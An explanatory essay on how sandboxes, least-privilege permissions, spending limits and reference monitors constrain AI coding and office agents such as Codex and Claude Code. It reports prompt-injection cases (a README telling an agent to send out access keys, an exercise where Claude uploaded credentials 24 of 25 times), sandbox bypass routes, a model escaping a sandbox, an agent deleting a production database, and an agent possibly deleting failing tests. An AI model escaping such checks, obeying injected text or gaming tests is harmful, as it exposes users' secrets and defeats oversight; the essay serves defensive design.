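# Environment-level constraints on AI agents: sandboxes, permissions, spending limits and reversible actions

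## Agents, scaffolding, training and environment

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again, until the task ends. People use agents to write software, file expense claims and do long research tasks on the web. Because agents act, their mistakes can affect real files, accounts and money. An environment-level constraint is a safeguard in the agent's surroundings. A component outside the model restricts what the agent's actions can affect, and no output of the model can lift the restriction. The case for such constraints is that they should keep working whatever caused the agent's behaviour, because they limit what it can reach and do not depend on what it is inclined to do. Judging that case takes some knowledge of what an agent consists of and where its behaviour comes from.

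### One task, from request to result

Suppose a developer opens a project on her laptop and asks her coding agent to fix a monthly report that shows the wrong dates for customers in Lisbon. The agent is similar to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, whose loop Bolin (2026) describes in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

A program on the laptop assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders are writable and whether the network is available, the current folder, and finally the developer's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on a remote server. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. In this case, it requests a shell command that prints the file with the date code. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and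 sends it to the model again.

Next the model requests a run of the tests, and they fail because the date conversion needs a time-zone package that the laptop lacks. The model then requests an install command. The package installer tries to connect to the internet, and the operating system blocks it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that, by default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only inside the project folder and use no internet connection. The installer prints an error, the program appends it to the prompt, and the model reads it like any other result. The model may now write the conversion without the package, or it may ask to go online. *Sandbox*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing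 it. Under these settings, the connection opens only if the developer approves. Some rounds later the model returns a message that the dates are right, and the loop stops.

That message is only a claim. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the developer, the outcome is the state of her files.

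Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) names four parts of an agent, all of which appear in the example. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools and runs the loop. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that executes, but notes that product makers use "harness" for everything except the model. For questions of safety, a single term is enough for both. Tools are the functions the model can request, such as a shell, a web search or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. In the example, it consists of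 the laptop, the project folder, the developer's login and a network connection that is closed by default.

The model only outputs text. The scaffold turns that text into a command, and the operating system runs it. Codex has the operating system launch each command with reduced permissions, and Wiesen notes that every process the command starts stays inside the same boundary. With the network closed, neither the installer nor any script inside the package can reach it, even though the model has never seen the script.

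The operating system's restriction blocks the agent's network connection whether or not the prompt includes a paragraph describing the sandbox. Without that restriction, only the model's compliance with the paragraph would keep the agent off the internet. The sandbox may also cover less than a user expects. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services and data, have to enforce their own limits.

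An agent also reads a lot of text that its user did not write. The time-zone package might come with a README file containing a line that tells any AI assistant to find the developer's access keys and send them to a certain address. This is prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains hidden instructions that it may follow as if its user had given them. It can happen because the README and the developer's request end up in the same prompt. OpenAI's interface labels items in the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the model has to learn to follow those labels and may learn to do so imperfectly. Scanning for malicious software does not solve the problem either, because a README can contain injected instructions without any harmful code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site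 GitHub that passes malware checks and still loads a poisoned README directly into the model's prompt.

### Where the behaviour comes from

In the example the agent ran the tests before it tried to install anything. Where did that order come from?

Possibly a programmer wrote it down. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a line between "workflows", in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents proper, in which the model directs its own process. One kind of workflow, prompt chaining, splits a task into fixed steps with a separate call to the model for each, and the programmer can put an ordinary program check, a "gate", between any two of them. A chained version of the bug fix could go like this:

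1. The first call names the file that contains the fault.
2. The second call proposes a patch.
3. The third call lists the packages that the patch needs.
4. A gate compares the list with the packages the company has approved, and halts the run if one is missing.
5. The program installs the packages and runs the tests.

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, expresses this arrangement as a formula. In a pipeline, the agent's action is a = f(π). Here π is the model's policy, meaning the probability of each possible output in a given situation, and f is handwritten logic that constrains and reworks what the model produces. The survey lists modularity and some interpretability as advantages of pipelines, and brittleness as a disadvantage, because a script works badly in circumstances its writer did not foresee.

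The order may instead have come from training. End-to-end training means training the model on whole tasks, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it learns planning and tool use without a programmer having to write them into the scaffold. Sang and colleagues call the result "model-native", and they drop f from their formula, so the agent's policy is simply π.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such training for Composer 2, the model behind the agent built into Cursor's code editor. Each training task supplies a codebase, an isolated container for running code, and a prompt x. The model produces an action a₁, receives the tool's response y₁, and repeats the cycle, drawing each action from π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), the probability distribution over the next action given the prompt and all earlier actions and responses. The training system collects a group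 of attempts at the same problem, scores them for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The developers don't specify when the model should read, edit or test. Sang and colleagues explain that developers took this route because teaching by imitation would require complete worked examples of long tasks, which are prohibitively expensive to produce, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a task and a way to score attempts at it.

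Training can produce habits that nobody asked for. During training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments and stop using any tool except the terminal. The team generally responded to such behaviour by adding further rewards. These habits are dispositions, meaning things an agent tends to do in a given situation, whatever produced the tendency. Running the tests first and obeying a README are also dispositions.

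Current products mix the two sources. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, so the model learned its habits around that scaffold. Hugging Face describes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each as a specific harness on a specific model, designed and optimised together, and notes that one model can behave very differently when its prompts, tools or loop change. Sang and colleagues' formula therefore probably describes where agents are heading better than it describes any product now on sale.

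Memory management is partway through moving from the scaffold into the model's training. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, it has to be shortened. Codex's scaffold tracks the length and, past a threshold, calls a service that compacts the conversation. In an early version, the user typed a command and the scaffold then sent the model special instructions for summarising. Cursor instead trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries, applying the reward for the finished task to the summaries written along the way as well. Cursor reports that this produced fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt.

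### What happens to a check when the steps move

The gate in the chained bug fix relied on a list of packages, which existed because step three told the model to write one. If an end-to-end trained model replaces the chain, it reads, edits, installs and tests in its own order. It no longer produces the list, and the gate no longer has a fixed place between steps three and five. The programmer might not notice the change, because the task still gets done.

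Something close to this happened in a system for building whole applications that Anthropic described in March 2026, though the check was for quality, not safety. One agent wrote code in "sprints", one feature at a time, and a second agent clicked through the running application after each sprint and graded it. The two agreed on the criteria before each sprint, including 27 for a single sprint on a game's level editor. A score below the threshold on any criterion failed the sprint. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work for long periods without having the work divided up. The engineer removed the sprints, so the second agent graded the application in a single pass at the end.

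Inspecting an agent's work only at the end is a sensible tradeoff for software quality, because a bug introduced in the second hour is still in the application in the fourth, and a final inspection can find it. Safety checks often need to happen sooner. If the agent sent the developer's access keys to a stranger in the second hour, an inspection at the end would be too late to prevent the leak.

Engineers will also keep removing scaffold components as part of ordinary maintenance. The same account holds that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. When engineers remove outdated planning steps, they could easily remove a safety gate that sits among them.

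The scaffold still handles every tool call, however the model arrived at it, and can inspect each one. Such a check survives the move better than a gate between steps, but it has to detect a problem from the form of a single command. A rule that matches the installer's name will miss a short Python script that downloads the same files. Cursor treated Composer 2's drift towards the terminal as a matter of good behaviour towards developers, but in a scaffold with its checks attached to the dedicated file-editing tool, edits made through the terminal would have bypassed those checks.

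A rule that blocks network connections applies whatever caused the attempt. A process may try to open a connection because of a step that a programmer scripted, a habit the model learned in training, a sentence in a README or a script buried in a package. The operating system refuses the connection in each case.

A constraint outside the model can still fail if programs are able to ignore it. Wiesen describes an early Windows version of the Codex sandbox that used environment variables, which are settings many programs check before going online, to send their traffic to a dead address. Most ordinary tools complied, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect, so Wiesen calls the arrangement "advisory". His team replaced it with firewall rules that do not depend on a program's cooperation.

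### Limits on reach and influences on disposition

Four kinds of environment-level constraint cover most of what an agent like the developer's can do. A sandbox with network controls restricts the agent's code to certain files and network destinations. Least-privilege permissions give the agent only the access its task needs, such as permission to read a customer database but not change it. Spending limits cap how much money the agent can use, and rate limits cap how many requests it can make in a given time. Reversible actions, such as changes to files under version control, let someone restore the earlier state or at least offset the effect.

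Developers also use prompts, safety training and classifiers to influence the agent's behaviour. Anthropic says its model-level defences shape "what the agent tends to do", as opposed to what it is able to do. A prompt might tell the agent never to install a package without asking. Safety training puts such a preference into the model's weights. Anthropic writes that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. A classifier is a separate model that flags suspicious incoming text or proposed actions. It can block an action, but because it is also a model, it can misjudge an action and let it through.

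Safeguards that depend on a model's tendencies are measured by how often they work. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. These figures are respectable, but the risk from prompt injection depends heavily on whether an attacker can try again.

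The system card for codex-1, a model that OpenAI trained for Codex, describes both approaches. OpenAI reports that the model refused 97% of requests in a synthetic set of malware tasks and 98% in a smaller set written by its policy experts. It also reports that codex-1 can run commands only in a container, which has no internet access while the agent is in control. The refusal rates might differ with other prompts, but the container's restrictions stay the same.

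A closed network blocks traffic regardless of its purpose, so it stops the agent from downloading the developer's time-zone package as well as from sending out her stolen keys. It also offers no protection inside the boundary. The agent is allowed to write to the project folder, so it could "fix" the Lisbon dates by deleting the failing test, and whether it does so depends on its disposition.

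## Why an environment-level constraint holds whatever produced the behaviour

In the Lisbon example, no agent can send out the developer's keys because the network is closed, but any agent can delete her tests because the folder is writable. A little notation shows why neither fact depends on the agent.

Let E stand for all the enforcement around an agent, such as blocked connections, read-only folders and a card limit. Let R(E) be the set of all states that any sequence of model outputs can reach while E is in force. A state covers everything somebody might care about: the contents of files, the balance of an account, who holds a copy of which data. Each state s has a loss L(s), and W(E) is the largest loss in the set:

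W(E) = max L(s), over all s in R(E)

A planning script, a habit from training and a poisoned README all change which outputs the model produces. But whatever it produces is one of the sequences that R(E) already covers, so no agent's loss can exceed W(E). The expected loss is a different quantity:

expected loss of agent A = Σ p(s) · L(s) ≤ W(E)

Here p(s) is the probability that a run by agent A ends in state s. Training and prompts change p(s), but they don't appear in W(E).

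A scaffold can act without calling the model, as when a prompt chain installs packages by itself. The bound therefore covers differently built agents only if E also restricts the scaffold, or if R(E) includes everything the scaffold can do.

Suppose two agents each have access to 500 dollars. One loses all of it in 1% of runs, the other in 0.1% of runs, and otherwise they lose nothing. W(E) is 500 dollars for both, but the expected losses are 5 dollars and 50 cents a run. Cutting the first agent's limit to 50 dollars would also bring its expected loss down to 50 cents, so on average a tenfold cut in reach is worth as much as a tenfold improvement in behaviour. The difference appears when the failure rates turn out to be wrong. If an attacker finds a prompt that works every time, the careful agent loses 500 dollars and the careless one loses 50. (The bound is also per run. If someone tops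 up the 500 dollars each time, a thousand runs could lose 500,000.)

W(E) is an upper bound on the loss from the worst possible sequence of outputs, which a weak model may never find. Anthropic splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and writes that the potential damage grows as capabilities and access expand. In this notation, only access raises W(E), while greater capability makes an agent more likely to cause losses that were already possible. This is probably the best way to understand the company's decision that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too high for release in April 2026.

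### What the enforcement has to be like

The bound is worth little if E has holes. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what enforcement requires. The report was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who can write and run any program. The panel looked for a way to limit what any running program could access, rather than trying to work out which users were malicious. An AI agent poses much the same problem, since it has legitimate access and writes new programs as it works.

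Anderson's answer was a mechanism called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism, each of which supports a different part of the bound.

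The mechanism must check every access. If some route bypasses it, R(E) contains states the designer never counted. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system on Honeywell hardware. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a modern route of this kind. An agent confined to the project folder could put malicious code into a formatting tool installed there. If the developer's editor runs that tool whenever she saves a file, the code runs outside the sandbox. So R(E) has to include what other programs later do with the files an agent leaves behind.

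The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Otherwise E can change during a run, and W(E) then describes a boundary that no longer exists. Codex therefore keeps its configuration directory read-only, even though it lies inside the folder where the agent may write. It does the same for the directory that holds Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically.

Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, which was arguably the monitor as a whole, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also doubted that hiring teams to break in could replace this verification. He wrote that when such a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown.

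Today's sandboxes meet this last requirement least well. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that this adds code that must be trusted, including complex code such as interpreters, and that bugs in it could let an agent bypass the policy. Anthropic relies on a track record instead of proof. It reports that standard components such as hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, held up across its products, while a network proxy it had built itself failed. A track record is good evidence, but the bound it supports is conditional, because losses stay below W(E) only as long as nobody finds a flaw.

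Anderson also listed the assumptions behind his monitor: the system has correctly identified every user, the machines are physically secure, communications are protected and the hardware works. The first assumption is problematic for agents because an agent that runs under the developer's login has her permissions, and a monitor that checks only the login cannot distinguish the agent's requests from hers.

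### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a flawless monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both belong to this class. He proved that they can enforce a policy only if it is a "safety property", which means that every violation happens at some definite point after which nothing can put it right. Let Γ be the set of permitted executions, σ one execution, σ[..i] its first i steps and τ any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if

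σ ∉ Γ implies that there is some i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

The monitor has to decide whether to allow each action when the program attempts it, without information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Access control works well within this limit. If the agent may connect only to listed addresses, it breaks the rule as soon as it tries to connect to any other address.

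A monitor cannot directly enforce a rule against leaking information. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only the execution that took place. Schneider notes that mechanisms described as preventing leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that also rules out leaks. One of his examples forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every send in the second.

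Strands Box can enforce a rule very like this one. According to Help Net Security, its checkpoints write to a shared history, so one rule can cover several tools. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has opened anything in a directory of customer records, whichever tool it used. This works only if every access is checked, as Anderson demanded. If the user grants the agent that directory directly in the configuration file, reads from it never reach the policy engine and so don't trigger the rule.

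Stricter substitute rules also block harmless actions. An agent that has read one customer record and then tries to look up a public holiday online is refused, even though no customer data would have left. The Lisbon developer's time-zone package was blocked for the same reason. She wanted to stop her keys from being sent out, but the rule the operating system could enforce was "don't connect".

The order of events also affects what a monitor can enforce. Suppose a rule forbids executions in which a customer pays and the seller doesn't deliver. In every honest sale there is a moment when the customer has paid and the goods haven't arrived, and the program could stop there. On Schneider's reasoning, a monitor that can only halt the program would have to refuse the payment, which makes the rule useless as it stands. An agent that books and pays for travel will often run into rules like this.

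When several monitors of this class run together, they enforce all of their rules at once. Ruling out further executions never breaks a safety property, so even a monitor that permits nothing satisfies every such rule. Adding a constraint therefore cannot raise W(E), unless the added code introduces a flaw of its own.

### Can any model output lift it?

The definition of R(E) gives a practical test for whether a safeguard is an environment-level constraint. The test allows the model to output anything, including the most harmful text anyone could write. If some output would get past the safeguard, the safeguard influences the agent's behaviour but does not limit its reach.

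A system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, fails as a constraint because the model can still produce the forbidden command. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes, and blames the reliance on an instruction instead of access control. Such instructions are appealing because they can express any policy and take one sentence to write.

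Classifiers are harder to categorise. A classifier runs outside the agent's model and its refusals are binding, but the model can try a different command with the same effect, and the classifier may let that one through. As long as one harmful sequence has any chance of getting past, the harmful state stays in R(E), so the classifier lowers the expected loss but leaves W(E) unchanged. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference monitor that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%, and can use optimisation techniques to search efficiently for harmless-looking inputs that get through.

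An approval step has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists leaving the sandbox and using the network among the actions for which Codex may need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode in which a separate agent, rather than a person, approves or denies actions that cross the boundary. Either kind of approver can open the boundary at the model's request, so anything an approver might grant belongs in R(E).

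One product can contain both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that when the company's own staff use Codex, it allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The block passes the test if no approver can override it, but the approval requirement fails even if it is a sensible precaution.

A scaffold hook is ordinary code that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, usually just before a tool call. Whether it passes depends on what it checks and where it is stored. A hook that removes the email tool, and whose file the agent cannot edit, passes for that tool. A hook that searches shell commands for the name of a download program fails, just as the rule that matched the installer's name did. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that checking only tool calls can leave gaps, and that designers have to find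 the level at which actions have a clear meaning. A rule about clicks and keystrokes would make no sense for an agent that operates a browser. The researchers point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the web requests that result from clicks.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It constrains an agent whatever the agent outputs, unless an output can exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The risk of escape is real, since Anthropic says it has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

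Two Anthropic products show why it matters where the decision to enforce a sandbox is made. In Claude Code, its coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user who clicks "approve", can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic reasoned that users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so the first version ran the entire agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine. The agent ran as an ordinary Linux user and could reach only a settings folder and the folder the user had chosen on the computer. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. No component could grant an exception, so the agent's output could not obtain one.

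Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's operating system and would survive an agent gaining full administrator rights inside it. The other four run inside, so an agent with those rights could switch them off. A careful estimate of W(E) would therefore rely only on the two outside mechanisms.

Anthropic later gave up part of this design. Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the agent loop ran inside it. Anthropic moved the loop out but still runs code inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections that code can use. This seems right for code. But Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, and for those the boundary is now the user's or administrator's choice of what to install.

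A boundary that no output can lift should also work for agents from different makers. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents tools that make Claude Code, Codex or Pi run every command in a Linux sandbox with access only to the folders and hosts the user allows. The three prototype sandboxes use different technologies but accept the same protocols. As expected, one boundary can enclose all three agents, but this is not yet evidence of how well it withstands attack.

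### How often model-level defences fail

The case for limiting reach would be weaker if developers could make dispositions reliable enough. Anthropic's prompt-injection rates for Claude Opus 4.7 are low but not zero, and repetition accounts for much of their rise from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5 or 6% after a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

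1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this comes to about 10% after a hundred attempts and 63% after a thousand. The measured figure after a hundred is somewhat lower, perhaps because 0.1% is rounded or because no attack works on some tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, from September 2025, reports that both that model and its predecessor, codex-1, scored 0.98 for ignoring injections during coding tasks. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show whose model is safer.

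An attack that comes through the user can succeed far more often than these rates suggest. In February 2026, in a controlled internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps, along with instructions to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repetitions of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

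The 96% comes from one prompt in one setting, so it is not a general failure rate. The defences failed because they compare what the agent does with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have helped, through network controls that block the upload whatever the intent and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

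That conclusion is an inference, since Anthropic does not report rerunning the exercise with those controls switched on. The inference is fairly safe for the file restriction, because an agent cannot send a file it cannot read. It is less safe for the network controls, because an agent can also upload data through a destination on the allowlist, as happened in a separate case with Cowork.

### Containment first or training first

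Anthropic advises developers to design for containment at the environment layer first and to steer the model's behaviour second, while OpenAI calls its investments in training and alignment "fundamental" and presents Codex features such as the sandbox as "additional protections".

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than their wording suggests. The sandboxes for their coding agents block network access by default and let the agent write in its workspace. Both companies also use a model to review actions. Anthropic says the model layer has to compensate where environmental defences are not available, and OpenAI recommends combining the sandbox with other protections.

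They do put different risks first. In the phishing exercise, the agent had access to something it never needed, and good character would not have helped it detect that the user had been tricked. In OpenAI's formatting-tool example, by contrast, the agent needs to write in the project folder to do its job, so the sandbox rightly allows it, and only training determines whether the agent plants malicious code there.

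Which should come first seems to depend on how far W(E) can be reduced without stopping the agent from doing its work. For an agent that fixes date bugs in a copy of the code, with no secrets nearby, W(E) can be close to nothing, and an occasional lapse does little harm. An agent that has to modify a live customer database has a high W(E) under any enforcement that lets it do the task, so most of its safety has to come from its dispositions. One practical advantage of Anthropic's order is that a developer can work out much of R(E) before the agent runs, whereas the failure rate of a model under attack can only be estimated, and the estimate goes out of date with the next attack.

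### Foreseeing harms and foreseeing needs

One objection is that somebody has to write the rules, and no designer can list every harmful thing that might happen, because agents find odd routes to their goals and attackers are inventive. A constraint that covers only the harms its designer thought of would give a false sense of security.

The standard approach is to use fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): base access on permission, and refuse everything else. The designer then has to foresee what the agent will need, which is a much shorter list than what could go wrong. Mistakes also come to light sooner, because somebody notices when the agent is refused a permission it needs, whereas a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until someone takes advantage of it. Strands Box follows this principle. Its policy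 engine denies any action it checks unless a rule permits it.

The reply to the objection is strong but incomplete, because a permission often allows more than it appears to. After data left Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function reachable through it. The designer still has to foresee harms, but only those that could come from what is permitted.

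Refusing by default can also stop the agent from working. Codex permits most reads because compilers and build tools depend on files scattered all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that this may also make configuration files containing access keys readable. Closing the network partly offsets that risk, because the agent can't send the keys out directly.

The more serious difficulty is that an agent needs different permissions for each request. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for suitable permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy should change, but by then the agent has read a page that strangers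 can write on. Clearing the agent's memory and working out a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

A model could write the policy for each task, and Help Net Security reports that AWS already encourages something similar. Brooker admits that rules for Strands Box can look hard to read and write, but says that leading coding agents write them well, and AWS supplies instructions to help them. If a person reviews those rules and locks them before the run begins, the agent's later outputs cannot lift them. But if a model revises the rules during the run, after reading the comments on issue 745, a stranger's comment could widen the agent's permissions.

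## Sandboxes and control of network traffic

An enforcement point has to apply the policy, whoever writes it. For shell commands this is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the network and every running process. To open a file, start another program or make a connection, a program has to make a system call, which the kernel either carries out or refuses. A sandbox adds rules about which calls the kernel allows.

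### One command from launch to refusal

Suppose the Lisbon developer's laptop runs Linux and the model requests `pip install tzdata`, which would fetch the missing time-zone package. The scaffold passes the command to a small launcher that gives up privileges before running it. The launcher might combine two standard Linux tools. Bubblewrap gives the command a private view of the file system, in which the project folder is writable and everything else is read-only or missing. Seccomp adds a filter that the kernel applies to every system call. The launcher also sets a flag that prevents the programs it starts from gaining privileges, so `sudo`, the usual way to act as administrator, doesn't work.

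The installer first opens its own code files, which are outside the project folder. The kernel lets it read them because the private view includes them. If the installer tried to save a package next to them, the kernel would return the error "Read-only file system".

Then the installer starts a helper process. The kernel allows this, and the helper inherits the same view and filter. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), on an open-source sandbox that relies on similar kernel features, notes that the limits last for the life of the process. The main reason to enforce a sandbox in the operating system is that its limits also apply to subprocesses. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a scaffold can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see the subprocesses the command launches. Attackers exploit this by calling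 a restricted tool through a permitted one.

Finally, the installer tries to reach the package index. A seccomp filter can check which system call a program makes and the plain numbers it passes, including the code that distinguishes an internet connection from a local one. It can't read the file name that a call refers to, so the launcher also needs bubblewrap. The installer's call matches the filter's rule for internet connections, so the kernel returns "Operation not permitted", and the installer prints a connection error and exits.

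When the sandbox blocks an action, the model reads an error message that may not reveal that a policy was responsible. If the sandbox hides a folder, a program that looks for it gets "No such file or directory", as if the folder didn't exist. If the sandbox has no network device, the error is "Network is unreachable", which could equally mean that the Wi-Fi is down. The model then has to guess the cause, and its guess depends on its training. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes agents that habitually tried to use the system's temporary folder, which the sandbox had made read-only, and then resorted to fragile workarounds such as copying whole repositories into the project folder. GitLab's engineers saw no meaningful risk in the temporary folder, and GitLab's documentation now lists it as writable. Such workarounds are a nuisance, but they all still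 go through the same kernel checks.

### What the sandbox shares with the host

The host is the machine the sandbox is supposed to protect. Isolation techniques differ mainly in how much of the host the agent's code still uses. A flaw in any shared part could let the code escape the sandbox.

A command sandboxed with Bubblewrap, seccomp or Landlock still runs on the developer's own kernel. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself to chosen folders. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove them. Seatbelt, the macOS counterpart, covers files, processes and the network in one set of rules.

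A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of processes and the network, but the program still runs on the host's kernel. Shah (2026), in *What Is an Agent Execution Sandbox?*, a guide from a company that sells coding agents, warns that one flaw in the software that runs containers can therefore compromise the host.

Google's gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. This kernel handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete guest kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

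| Technique | What the agent's code shares with the host | What has to fail for the agent to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap, seccomp | The kernel, and whichever of the user's files the rules expose | The kernel, through a call that the rules permit |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel or the software that sets up the container |
| gVisor | The hardware and a limited set of kernel calls | Usually gVisor's own kernel, and then the host's kernel as well |
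| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor or one of its simulated devices |

Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to verify completely. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Any one machine runs only part of it, but a sandbox that relies on the kernel alone is still far from meeting that standard. The main argument for virtual machines is that a hypervisor is usually much smaller than the kernel.

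Any technique in the table can also fail without having a flaw, if the owner's settings expose too much. A virtual machine protects very little if the developer's whole home folder is attached to it. Even attaching a smaller folder can expose other files, because the folder may contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow such links before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it.

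NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists three mandatory controls: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and writes to configuration files anywhere. It also recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel, but doesn't make this mandatory. This order makes sense because an attacker who can upload the developer's keys doesn't need a rare kernel flaw.

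### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different technique for each of its three main agent products.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers and discards the files when the session ends. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so Anthropic worries mostly about protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers isolated from one another, which are familiar problems for any cloud company. This setup also leaves the agent without a lasting workspace or access to the files on the user's machine.

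Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and became less attentive as the requests accumulated. It then added a sandbox with much the same default rules as Codex's, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and permission requests fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions rather than security, but having fewer requests also helps security because users are more likely to read them.

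Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses which folder to attach, and Cowork can attach it as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option is useful for office work, where losing a file is often worse than getting a bad new one, but an agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

The virtual machine also keeps out the monitoring software that many firms install on employees' computers. This software detects Cowork only as a single process and can't show what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Strong isolation can therefore make it harder to notice what an agent does inside the sandbox.

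Anthropic's rule for choosing between these patterns is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise, so a developer can use weaker isolation than an accountant. But the rule depends on developers actually supervising, and the 93% approval rate gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### The Codex defaults

In November 2026 OpenAI described the standard settings of the Codex sandbox, which it calls the `:workspace` profile. This profile, which the Lisbon developer encountered, allows broad read access, limits writes to the project folder and blocks network access. Users can choose other profiles. A profile for sorting photographs might allow access only to the pictures folder and block network access, while one for code review might allow access to online documentation and make the source files read-only.

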